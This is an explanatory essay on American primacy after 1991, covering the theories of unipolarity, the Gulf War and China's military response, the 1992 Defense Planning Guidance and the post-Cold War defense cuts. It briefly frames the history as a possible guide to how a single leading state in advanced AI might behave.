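# The post-1991 unipolar moment: what the United States did with primacy, and what it suggests about a single leader in AI

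## What was the unipolar moment, and what should a sole superpower be expected to do?

The unipolar moment is the period after the Cold War in which the United States had no rival of comparable power. For four decades before that, world politics was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union each leading a bloc of allies and competing for influence almost everywhere. That arrangement ended in little more than two years. In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending troops to save them, and on November 9 East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. Germany reunified in October 1990. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, disbanded in July 1991. A coup by hardliners in Moscow failed that August, and the Soviet Union dissolved into fifteen states in December.

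The name slightly predates the last of those events. The American columnist Krauthammer (1990) used it in *The Unipolar Moment*, an essay adapted from a lecture he gave seven weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He disputed the common forecast that power would now disperse to Japan, Germany, China and a diminished Soviet Union. He argued that wealth alone does not make a great power, pointing to how Germany and Japan kept a low profile in the Gulf crisis. In his view, only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. He dismissed the coalition then gathering in the Gulf as "pseudo-multilateralism", in which one country acts essentially alone and recruits others for appearances.

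The word "moment" has misled people about how long Krauthammer expected American primacy to last. He thought equals to the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so", which he put at three or four decades, or one decade if Americans ruined their economy. Yet *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article by the Yale political scientist Nuno Monteiro, cites "unipolar moment" as an example of the 1990s belief that American primacy would soon end.

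Academic writers use a tighter definition. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) defines a pole as a state that holds an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way, and that also excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and competent institutions. A system is unipolar when only one state meets this definition. Japan did not meet it in 1990 because its armed forces fell far short of its economy, and Russia after 1991 had a nuclear arsenal but too weak an economy.

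That describes the strongest state's resources, not whether other states obey it. If it could control how all the others behave abroad, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy; in a unipolar system, other states remain free to refuse its demands. Primacy means both the position of the strongest state in such a system and the policy of keeping that position.

### How large was the lead?

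The United States became the sole superpower because its rivals declined, not because it grew. Krauthammer estimated its share of world output in 1990 at between 22 and 26 percent, roughly what it had been all century except just after the Second World War, when its competitors were still recovering. The Soviet Union then dissolved, and Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, point to the accelerating decline of Russia's economy and armed forces that followed, and to stagnation in Japan. Krauthammer (2002), in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, estimated that American military spending exceeded that of the next twenty countries combined. He also quoted the historian Paul Kennedy, who had popularized the phrase "imperial overstretch" in the 1980s but now wrote of the disparity that "nothing has ever existed like" it.

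Ikenberry and colleagues assembled a fuller comparison for 2006, when the lead was still close to its widest.

| Country | Share of world GDP, market exchange rates (%) | Military spending ($ billion) | Share of world military spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5 | 528.6 | 46 |
| Japan | 9.1 | 43.9 | 4 |
| Germany | 6.0 | 36.9 | 3 |
| China | 5.5 | 49.5 | 4 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 59.2 | 5 |
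| France | 4.6 | 53.0 | 5 |
| Russia | 2.0 | 34.7 | 3 |

At market exchange rates the American economy was five times the size of China's, but adjusted for purchasing power it was little more than twice the size, with the shares at 22.5 and 9.7 percent. The article's text states that the United States "likely" outspent the rest of the world combined on defense, but its own table puts the American share slightly below half. The lead was enormous either way, and defense took only about 4 percent of American GDP, against an average of nearly 10 percent between 1950 and 1970. Spending on military research was even more lopsided. The United States spent $75.5 billion on it in 2004, about seven times the total for Britain, France, Germany and Japan together.

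The standard description of what the money bought is "command of the commons", a phrase the political scientist Barry Posen used in 2003. The commons are the places that belong to no state and that everyone must cross: the high seas, outer space and, in practice, most of the world's airspace. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro explains command as the ability to deny any other country the use of them. At its nineteenth-century peak, Britain aimed for a navy equal to the next two combined. Monteiro counts eighteen countries with ocean-going war fleets and finds the American one larger than the other seventeen together. The United States could send a large force to any continent and supply it there, and no other country could mount a major expedition outside its own region without American help.

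Despite American command of the commons, other powers could still contest American forces in or near their own territory, as Ikenberry and colleagues note. Sea power also does not cancel a nuclear deterrent. That command gave Washington access to nearly every conflict but did not guarantee a good result in any of them.

### Would others push back?

Most of the argument about unipolarity concerns balancing, which means acting to offset a stronger state's power. In hard balancing, a state builds up its own arms or joins a military alliance. Soft balancing uses diplomacy, institutions, economic ties or the refusal of bases to make the stronger state's actions harder without using force. States can instead go along with the leader, which the literature calls bandwagoning or accommodation.

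Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, and Christopher Layne, who applied the theory to the American case in 1993, expected other states to balance against the United States fairly soon. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to judge the others partly by what they could do, and a state without a rival could do a great deal. In a passage from 2000 that Monteiro quotes, Waltz wrote that weaker states will worry about the future conduct of even a moderate and forbearing leader, because the absence of serious threats gives it wide latitude. He expected that latitude to tempt the leader as well. Robert Jervis, writing in the collection that Ikenberry and colleagues introduce, gives three reasons for the temptation. Nobody stands in the way, a state's interests and fears both expand with its reach, and people who like the present worry more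 about losing it, so a dominant power may try to remake the world even when the world already suits it.

In a debate on Monteiro's book, published as *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), Layne pointed to earlier bids for mastery. The Habsburgs under Charles V and Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler all failed because of both hostile alliances and their own over-extension.

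This theory sets no deadline for a new balance of power to form, so every decade without one can count as a delay. In 1993 Waltz still described the system as an altered bipolarity and expected Japan and Germany to become ordinary great powers, which they did not. Layne offered a partial reply in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), where he accused his opponents of confusing the absence of a new balance of power with the absence of attempts to create one. He argued that second-tier states might build up strength simply to act without American permission, which he called "leash-slipping", and end unipolarity that way. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any increase in another country's independence can now count as evidence for it.

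Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, started from the same premise, that states respond to power, but drew the opposite conclusion. A moderately strong leader invites a coalition, but past some threshold opposing it becomes too difficult and risky, and other states stop trying. Earlier coalitions also formed against continental states that were close to their victims, whereas two oceans separate the United States from every other major power, making it harder to threaten and less frightening to them. Coalitions are also hard to organize, because each member would rather have the others bear the risk.

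Wohlforth argued that unipolarity would be peaceful as well as durable. In his view, having no contest for first place removes the rivalry behind the worst wars of the past, and the leader has the means and the motive to calm quarrels among the states below it. He saw American withdrawal as the main danger. He allowed that his argument applied with less force to regional powers and to small states without close ties to Washington. That caveat matters because India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, the year his article appeared. Monteiro calls it the only war between major powers in the unipolar era up to 2011. It ended after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, so Wohlforth's defenders can cite it as well as his critics.

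### Why would a leader tie its own hands?

In his 2001 book *After Victory*, John Ikenberry argues that what a leading state does with its advantage matters more than the size of that advantage. He reasons that a newly dominant state can coerce the others, but coercion needs constant policing and the state's advantage will not last forever. It takes less effort to practice strategic restraint, which means limiting its own use of power, often by accepting rules and institutions that give weaker states a voice and some protection. Weaker states then comply more willingly, and the leader gets an order that may outlive its lead. On this argument, Ikenberry and colleagues write, the leader will try to "lock in" an international order that reflects its interests and values.

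All this depends on credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be harmful to the promiser or impossible. The theory's hardest problem is explaining why anyone should rely on the leader's signature on a treaty if no other state can punish it for walking out. Ikenberry answers that a leader that breaks its commitments to institutions loses cooperation and legitimacy, and that an open democracy gives foreigners some view of its decisions and some access to them. The same 2009 article also presents the opposite hypothesis, that a leader with no peer competitor, meaning no state able to match it militarily on a global scale, may neglect the common good and shift burdens onto others because it can. Michael Mastanduno, one of the article's three authors, expects both kinds of behavior at once and describes the leader as a "system maker and privilege taker".

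Monteiro makes a different objection, that the institutions Ikenberry has in mind date from the beginning of the Cold War, when the United States had a powerful enemy and needed friends. Their survival after 1991 may be due to habit or to something particular to America, which would make it weak evidence of how sole superpowers behave in general. This seems right, but it leaves open the more interesting question of whether commitments made under threat still constrain a state once the threat has gone. Krauthammer would see the same coalitions and Security Council votes as cover for a United States acting essentially alone. His reading and Ikenberry's predict different behavior only when a rule forbids something the leader badly wants to do.

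### Monteiro's path from primacy to war

Monteiro accepts much of Wohlforth's case. He agrees that war between great powers is impossible while there is only one of them, and he also expects the other major powers to mostly go along with the leader. But he wanted to explain why the United States had been at war in thirteen of the first twenty-two years after 1989. His explanation depends on the states that Wohlforth's theory mostly leaves out.

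He sorts countries other than the leader by whether they could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against it. Those that could are major powers, which in practice means the other nuclear-armed states. The rest are minor powers, a category that includes both Japan and the tiny Pacific island of Niue. When there are two or more great powers, a minor power in trouble with one can seek protection from another. The quarrel then becomes a confrontation between great powers, which makes them more cautious, and the patron can also discipline its client. Under unipolarity, the threatened state has no other great power to turn to. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said, "We don't have a patron anymore."

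Most minor powers accommodate the leader. Monteiro calls those that don't "recalcitrant minor powers." They tend to have a grievance against a neighbor that the leader protects, so they value the existing order less and will run greater risks to change it. He compares them with Japan in 1941 and with Egypt and Syria in 1973, which found the status quo unacceptable and attacked opponents they knew were stronger. A recalcitrant state lacks allies, so it arms itself, and only nuclear weapons would permanently end its vulnerability.

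The leader has strong reasons to stop a smaller state from acquiring nuclear weapons. An arsenal would make a hostile government almost permanently immune to coercion, might set off a regional arms race, and could encourage more states to balance against the leader. So the leader demands that the program end. If the smaller state fights, it will probably lose, but if it concedes, it will certainly be vulnerable to a power whose future intentions it cannot know. Neither side can reassure the other, so the likely result is preventive war, which is fought to stop an opponent from growing stronger when no attack is imminent. War can also start less dramatically, when a minor power tests the limits with a small land grab or a change of alignment and misjudges what the leader will tolerate. Either kind of war gives every other recalcitrant state a reason to arm faster.

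How often this happens depends on the leader's strategy. Monteiro distinguishes three strategies by how they treat existing borders, alignments and the distribution of power. Under *defensive dominance*, the leader tries to preserve all of them, but recalcitrant states cannot be sure it will continue to do so, so they still arm and the leader still objects. Under *offensive dominance*, the leader tries to change at least one in its own favor, for example by replacing a hostile government, which puts such states in immediate danger. Under *disengagement*, the leader lets others revise the order as they please. This keeps it out of wars but allows wars among all other states, including major powers. It works only if the leader gives up its alliances and forward bases in every region beyond its own, because a partial withdrawal leaves recalcitrant states as nervous as before.

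Monteiro classifies US strategy from 1990 to 2001 as defensive dominance everywhere except Africa, which the United States largely left alone after Somalia. He classifies its strategy in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005 as offensive dominance. The United States never disengaged globally, so that part of his theory rests on reasoning alone. In his 2014 book, Monteiro added an account of how long primacy can last. He argues that nuclear weapons already guarantee the survival of the major powers, so they have little need to challenge the leader militarily unless it tries to hold back their economic growth or extend its military dominance in their regions.

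Michael Beckley, in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, disputed both halves of the argument. He argued that rising powers want more than survival, and that China has aims, including Taiwan, that a defensive American posture won't satisfy. On minor powers, he pointed out that every state that sought nuclear weapons had started before 1991. (The reactor that Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 is a possible exception.) Both superpowers had also clashed with small states throughout the Cold War. A leader without a rival also has less reason to care what happens in remote places, so it may be more able to attack but less interested in doing so.

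The point about nuclear programs damages Monteiro's argument if he means that unipolarity makes states want the bomb. It does less damage to the claim about patrons, which concerns what happens to a state that already wants the bomb. Testing that claim requires a comparison between weak states with a patron and weak states without one, which a count of American wars can't provide.

### What would count as evidence?

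A long stretch without hard balancing would count against Waltz and Layne, but it would do little to decide among the others. Wohlforth would attribute it to the size of the leader's advantage, Ikenberry to other states' consent to its leadership, and Monteiro to the security that nuclear weapons give the major powers. Cases where one of these causes weakens while another holds are more useful for comparing the explanations, such as when the leader breaks a rule while its lead is intact, or when the lead shrinks while the rules stay in place.

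| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz and Layne: unchecked power, then balancing | The United States abuses its freedom of action; major powers arm or ally against it within a decade or two | Decades pass without serious balancing, even after American conduct gives cause for it |
| Wohlforth: the gap deters challengers | Major powers avoid military rivalry with Washington and with each other, even when they resent its conduct | A hostile coalition forms while the gap is still wide, or major powers fight despite American engagement |
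| Ikenberry: restraint through institutions | The United States keeps to rules when they hurt, and loses cooperation when it breaks them | It ignores rules at will and others cooperate as before |
| Monteiro: great-power peace, wars with the weak | Repeated wars with states that lack a patron, and faster arming by similar states after each one | Long peace with such states under an active American strategy, or equally frequent wars with states that have patrons |

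Some writers on advanced AI think one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and keep that position. They look to the years after 1991 because no other modern case shows how a state uses its power when so little constrains it, and how the rest of the world responds.

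## What did the 1991 Gulf War show, and how did rivals adapt?

The coalition that Krauthammer called pseudo-multilateral went to war about four months after his lecture. Iraq had occupied Kuwait since August 1990. At the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union, for years Iraq's main arms supplier, voted to authorize force, and China abstained. American and allied aircraft began bombing on January 17, 1991, and continued for 43 days. The ground campaign took only the last 100 hours. The coalition had secretly moved two corps west during the bombing, and they swung around the end of the Iraqi line while US Marines attacked straight through the defenses near the coast. Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, stood and fought farther back.

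Coalition losses were lower than almost anyone had expected. The defense analyst Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), counts 240 killed out of 795,000 coalition troops, 540,000 of whom were American. That is less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, which some forecasters had used as their model. Even the closest published forecast was three times too high. Iraq fielded several hundred thousand men, but nobody has a reliable figure for the size of its army or the number of its dead. The equipment losses are clearer. VII Corps, which made the main armored attack, destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost at most 36 armored vehicles to enemy fire. The coalition lost 38 aircraft in combat, according to the General Accounting Office's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997).

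### Did the weapons win it?

Four technologies got most of the credit. The F-117 stealth aircraft was hard for Iraqi radar to detect. Laser-guided bombs steered toward a spot that an aircraft marked with a beam. Global Positioning System receivers helped columns cross desert that had no landmarks, even though the satellite network was still incomplete. Thermal sights detected the heat of tanks through darkness and blowing sand. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* recounts that American commanders promoted the war as a preview of all future war. Defense writers began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision strikes and better information would replace armored battles.

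The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared such claims with the strike records. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the munitions the coalition used and 84 percent of their cost. (Elsewhere the report gives a ratio of one guided munition to nineteen unguided, which is 5 percent.) The Defense Department had reported that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets. GAO put the chance that a planned F-117 strike hit its target at between 41 and 60 percent, partly because crews often could not release their bombs and about a third of the reported hits lacked support or conflicted with other data. Every target in GAO's sample took at least two bombs, and the average was four, although a manufacturer had advertised "one target, one bomb" for its laser guidance system.

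No F-117 was lost or damaged in the war, but the auditors noted that it flew fewer missions than any other attack aircraft, always at night and at medium altitude, where few aircraft of any kind were lost or damaged. The overall casualty rate was 1.7 aircraft per 1,000 strikes, so the most likely number of losses for any type flying the same missions was zero. The F-117's record is consistent with stealth working well, but it doesn't prove that stealth kept the aircraft safe.

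Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud*, a rebuttal of an earlier summary of the audit, complained that GAO made stealth and guided bombs look no better than older and cheaper systems. The complaint has some merit, because GAO reported no apparent link between a weapon's cost and its performance while admitting that its data were too poor for a full comparison. But GAO also acknowledged that destroying small targets took far fewer guided bombs than unguided ones, and that the performance of some advanced systems "may well have been unprecedented". The audit shows that the weapons were oversold, but it doesn't explain why so few coalition soldiers died, which is mostly a question about the ground war.

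### Biddle's test

Biddle shows that the ground troops met a good deal of resistance, so bombing had not already broken the Iraqi army. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and by his most cautious count at least 600 of them fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better American tanks don't explain the attackers' low losses either. The Marines mostly drove 1960s models without thermal sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a highly practiced opposing force equipped to imitate Soviet T-72 tanks almost always beats American units with the newest equipment. Iraqi incompetence alone can't explain the low losses, since earlier attackers who also far outclassed their enemies lost proportionally at least ten times as many men.

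Biddle himself argues that the causes multiplied each other's effects. Advanced weapons made ordinary mistakes catastrophic when the attacker was skilled enough to exploit them. Republican Guard crews left their tanks on the surface behind piles of sand, which were visible from thousands of meters away on the flat desert and barely slowed a tank round. Their forward outposts sent no warning of the American approach. Weeks of bombing had also taught crews to leave their vehicles and run for shelters under attack, so when the first tanks exploded, many thought it was another air raid.

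He tests this on the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On the afternoon of February 26, in a sandstorm, three companies of an American cavalry regiment ran into a Guard brigade in prepared positions. One company, with nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113, while Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. Army and Defense Department researchers later surveyed the ground, interviewed participants and reconstructed the movements of each vehicle. Analysts could then use that record to simulate the battle on a computer, changing one or two conditions at a time.

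| American technology | Iraqi errors | American formation | Simulated American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions, no warning | Tight | 2 |
| As in the battle | None | Tight | Almost 50 |
| As in the battle | No warning | Tight | 5 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions | Tight | About 2 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | Tight | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | Tight | 16 |
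| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | Tight | 40 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions, no warning | Strung out | More than 25 |

Giving the Iraqis a warning changed almost nothing, and giving them proper positions raised American losses by three vehicles. Doing both raised losses by nearly fifty vehicles, about 70 percent of the attacking force. Correcting either Iraqi error therefore mattered far more when the other was corrected too. This is because a thermal sight that sees through a sandstorm is useful only if there is something above ground to see, and empty tanks are easy targets however well their crews have dug them in.

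Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. He offers this as a warning to Washington against overconfidence. Planners in Baghdad or Beijing would find little comfort in the same table, because a defender who corrected only one of the two errors still lost everything. The "error-free" row also assumes crews as good as American ones in every other respect, a standard few armies could expect to reach.

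Several analysts disputed the argument, and Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) sets out their objections with his replies. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that he had generalized from one short engagement. He answered that the simulations take up only eight of forty pages and that the rest draws on the wider war. Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. He cited Marines with older equipment who repelled an Iraqi attack at the Burqan oil field without loss, and American tanks that won at Wadi al-Batin at close range, where the Iraqis' guns should have been effective. Biddle replied that defenders often suffer few losses, so Burqan is weak evidence about frontal assaults. He added that at least 76 Iraqi T-72s at Wadi al-Batin scored no more than eleven hits but knocked out four of the best American tanks.

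These replies seem right about the loss rate, which Biddle set out to explain. Press asked the looser question of why the war was so one-sided, which is closer to what a government that feared an American attack would want to know. On that question, the two men's theories imply that a badly trained army would have equally little chance of success.

### What China took from the war

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), resembled Iraq's more than America's. General Zhang Zhen, who ran the PLA's National Defense University, organized seminars on the war as soon as it ended and called the coalition's victory "a great revolution in the history of military thought" (Lai, 2016, *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*). On January 13, 1993, Jiang Zemin, the Communist Party leader, presented a new strategic guideline, the principles by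 which the PLA plans and prepares for war. Under it, the PLA was to prepare to win "local wars under modern especially high-technology conditions". The PLA had also expected local wars under its 1988 guideline, but that guideline did not describe how to fight them or with what forces. For decades before 1988, the PLA had prepared for a long defensive war on Chinese soil. Under the 1993 guideline, it was to plan for short campaigns on the coast and borders, with a much larger role for ships and aircraft.

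Historians of the guideline disagree somewhat about its cause. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (2018), Taylor Fravel attributes it to what the Gulf War had revealed about combat. He argues that a growing threat can't explain the change, since Chinese leaders then considered their regional surroundings the "best ever". Lai describes Jiang's speech as gloomy and puts more weight on Taiwan, which seemed to be moving toward formal independence just as the Soviet collapse had removed the counterweight to Washington. The two accounts are largely compatible, since the PLA could learn from the Gulf War how it might have to fight and see Taiwan as the place where it might have to do so. Fravel and Lai both attribute the two-year delay to the power struggle that followed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and that Deng Xiaoping settled only in late 1992.

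The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 showed how little the PLA could yet do about an American intervention. In June 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, his alma mater. China responded with military exercises and fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan that summer, and again in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China had no good means of finding and hitting them, and Lee won. The 1993 guideline had already made Taiwan the focus of China's military modernization, but the crisis gave planners the specific problem of how to stop carriers from coming close.

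China chose to build missiles instead of a fleet that could match the American one. In a war over Taiwan, Lai notes, China's large surface ships would be easy targets for the US Navy. Long-range missiles on land could threaten ships and air bases without China having to control the sea, an approach that American analysts call anti-access. A 1987 treaty barred Washington and Moscow from having ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, but China had not signed it and was free to build them. Missiles were also among the few modern weapons that China could develop largely by itself, according to *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

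Buying weapons was faster than developing them. China ordered Russian destroyers armed with supersonic anti-ship missiles after the crisis and received the first at the end of 1999. The DF-21D, a ballistic missile China developed to hit a moving carrier, had reached initial operating capability by December 2010, according to the American commander in the Pacific. That was almost eighteen years after the guideline and more than fourteen after the carriers had sailed. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. China has never fired a DF-21D in war, and the PLA has not fought a major campaign since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so the skill of its crews, the most important variable in Biddle's argument, remains unknown.

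### How hard are the weapons to copy?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that latecomers have largely lost the "advantage of backwardness", the ability to catch up quickly by using the leader's research without paying for it. International relations scholars had generally assumed that latecomers had this advantage. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years after Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. China's J-20 fighter followed the American F-22 by about twelve years, and the Gillis doubted that it matched the F-22.

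The brothers attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has a vast number of parts that must work together within tiny tolerances, and much of the knowledge needed to achieve this is in engineers' experience, not in documents. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy may bring home an engine's design and still leave his country unable to build a reliable enough engine. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the brothers point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. They also cite China's trouble with the engine of the J-15, an older and simpler carrier fighter.

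That article was partly a reply to Robert Farley, who had raised two omissions in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). The Gillis said little about the arms trade and left out legal barriers, such as export controls and intellectual property law, which also keep Chinese firms from the components and tools they need. His point about law matters for how long a lead can last. The leader can count on a delay caused by complexity, but any part caused by export controls depends on decisions that governments can reverse. Some of the Gillis' evidence is also out of date, since China now equips the J-20 with Chinese engines.

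A larger limitation is that the Gillis' argument concerns imitation, and China's most effective counter, the DF-21D missile, had no American equivalent for China to copy. China could endanger a carrier without building one as good. The Gillis may well be right that copying a leader's best weapons now takes decades, but the leader can lose much of its freedom of action near a rival's coast sooner than that.

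### The nuclear inference

Few states had the money for either course. Writers on proliferation usually credit Krishnaswamy Sundarji, a former head of the Indian army, with the bluntest lesson for the rest, which was never to fight the United States without nuclear weapons. The war supported this only indirectly. The coalition attacked even though Iraq had chemical weapons, but no one can know whether nuclear weapons would have deterred it. The air campaign did show that bombing was a poor way to remove a hidden program. American intelligence had found so few of Iraq's nuclear facilities that, by GAO's account, the coalition targeted less than 15 percent of them. UN inspectors uncovered and dismantled most of the program afterward, which was possible only because Iraq had lost. A government that reasoned as Sundarji did would therefore want to finish its bomb before provoking a war, and to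 hide the work until then.

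## Did the United States plan to stop any rival from rising, and why did it cut its own forces?

While other governments studied the Gulf War for ways to resist the United States, a small group of Pentagon officials was working out how to keep the lead the war had shown. They were writing the Defense Planning Guidance, a classified document in which the secretary of defense tells the armed services what to prepare for over the next several years. A draft reached the *New York Times* in March 1992, and critics have cited it ever since as a plan for permanent American supremacy.

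### The draft of February 1992

*Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, contains most of the drafts, with long passages censored. Lewis "Scooter" Libby ran the project under Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's head of policy. Abram Shulsky, an intelligence official, wrote an overview in September 1991 that already described the United States as the only superpower, though the Soviet Union still existed. Zalmay Khalilzad, who worked for Libby, is usually credited with the version of February 18, 1992. They were writing for Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, who followed the work closely, and Libby took care to match Cheney's preferences.

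In *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (1992), Dale Vesser circulated the February draft inside the Pentagon and asked for responses by the end of the week. The draft's first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" as threatening as the Soviet Union had been. Its reasoning was that a challenger on that scale would need the resources of an entire region, so the United States should keep any hostile power from dominating Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet territory or Southwest Asia, which includes the Persian Gulf.

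The 1992 draft Defense Planning Guidance proposed two ways to keep a rival from rising. The first was to run an international order that served the advanced industrial countries well enough that they would see no reason to challenge American leadership, which resembles Ikenberry's argument. The second, closer to Wohlforth's, was to stay so far ahead militarily that nobody could hope to catch up quickly. This included "reconstitution", the ability to rebuild large forces if a new global threat appeared, for which planners counted on seven or eight years' warning. The draft also claimed for the United States a "preeminent responsibility" to deal with wrongs that threatened its own interests or its allies', and called for it to be ready to act alone when it could not organize a collective response.

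The *Times* had already published one leak from the project. In February a source gave its reporter Patrick Tyler seven war scenarios, including wars with Iraq and North Korea and a campaign against a resurgent Russia. The source complained that the military was inventing alarming scenarios to protect its budget. On March 8 Tyler reported on the draft guidance itself, which he got from someone who thought the debate should be public.

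It was an election year, and politicians from both parties criticized the draft. Senator Joseph Biden called it "literally a Pax Americana". Edward Kennedy thought the Pentagon was looking for new ways to justify Cold War levels of military spending, and Patrick Buchanan, who was challenging President George H. W. Bush for the Republican nomination, predicted endless intervention in other people's quarrels. The extracts also included a warning against purely European security arrangements that would undermine NATO, and many readers concluded that the Pentagon counted Germany and Japan among its potential competitors. Bush said he had not read the draft. His staff prepared him to tell the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, that he wanted a stronger and more united Europe.

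Libby then rewrote the draft, replacing "rival" with "hostile power" and "preeminent responsibility" with "U.S. leadership", and giving allies more space. In May the *Times* reported that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking new superpowers. The same month, Wolfowitz assured Cheney that the text was "still a rather hard-hitting document" and kept the substance Cheney had liked in February. A public version appeared in the administration's last weeks as Cheney (1993), *Defense Strategy for the 1990s*, better known as the Regional Defense Strategy, and received little press coverage.

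The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), agrees with Wolfowitz that little had changed between the draft and the published strategy. Drawing on the declassified record, he argues that the draft summed up what Bush and his advisers had believed since 1989, and that the colleagues who disliked it objected to its language, not its aims. He concedes that the published strategy does not explicitly repeat the goal of preventing a new hostile superpower, but calls this a distinction without a difference. In fact the published strategy does state that goal, since Cheney wrote in it that his approach would help "to preclude the emergence of a hostile power" able to pose a threat comparable to the Soviet one.

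The editing did change the part that mattered to Japan and Germany, though. The February draft called for deterring potential competitors "from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", which could include Japan or a united Europe. Cheney's published version targeted hostile and undemocratic powers, and he expected allies to take on more responsibility as they grew stronger.

### The aim after 1993

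Bill Clinton had promised deeper defense cuts than Bush, and his deputy campaign manager dismissed the leaked draft as "an excuse for big budgets". Once Clinton took office, his advisers settled on much the same aim as the draft's. In September 1993 Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, described the United States as the era's dominant power, and in 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advocated "full spectrum dominance".

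George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002, which also prepared the ground for the invasion of Iraq, returned to the blunt language of the leaked draft, though it was written for publication. American forces were to be strong enough to dissuade adversaries from building up in the hope of "surpassing, or equaling, the power of the United States". By 2017 this policy had clearly failed to dissuade some of them. The first Trump administration made competition with Russia and China the central problem of its strategy, according to Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025).

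The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which the second Trump administration released that December, rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination". It criticizes foreign policy elites for convincing themselves after the Cold War that the country needed to dominate the entire world permanently. Gotkowska and Kohut (2025), in *The new US National Security Strategy*, take that rejection at face value. They read the document as ending the pursuit of dominance and accepting a multipolar world with unequal poles.

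That reading fits the document's language better than its goals. In the same document, the White House says it wants the United States to remain the most powerful country "for decades to come", with the world's strongest economy and most capable military, and to be "preeminent" in the Western Hemisphere. It also says that no other nation may become dominant enough to threaten American interests, which is close to the first objective of 1992.

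| Document | Aim toward other powers | Position sought for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance, February 1992 | Prevent a new rival on the Soviet scale; deter competitors from seeking a larger role | A military lead that nobody could quickly overcome |
| Regional Defense Strategy, January 1993 | Keep hostile, undemocratic powers from dominating critical regions | Leadership of the democracies and a decisive lead in key military technologies |
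| National Security Strategy, September 2002 | Dissuade adversaries from trying to match or surpass American power | Forces strong enough to discourage the attempt |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | Prevent global domination by others, and in some cases regional domination | The strongest military and economy, without "global domination" |

The larger break in 2025 is in method. The White House now endorses regional balances of power and wants wealthy allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions. In 1993 Cheney argued against returning to a world in which several military powers balanced one another, because their struggles might eventually force the United States to step in at much higher cost. Pentagon officials now complain that Europeans haven't done enough to organize their own defense, a prospect that worried their predecessors in 1992.

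None of these texts is binding, and Chatham House points out that few administrations have followed their own strategies closely. Budgets and troop numbers are better evidence of what a government wanted, and both fell in the 1990s.

### The peace dividend

The money that governments saved on defense after the Cold War became known as the peace dividend. In the American case it was large.

| | About 1989 | About 2000 |
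|---|---|---|
| Defense spending as a share of GDP | 5.5% | 3% |
| Active-duty troops | 2.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Troops in Europe | More than 300,000 | Just over 100,000 |
| Nuclear warheads in the stockpile | About 22,200 | About 10,600 |

(The warhead counts come from figures the Pentagon declassified in 2010, and they leave out retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Some of the fall in the GDP share reflects the economic growth of the 1990s.)

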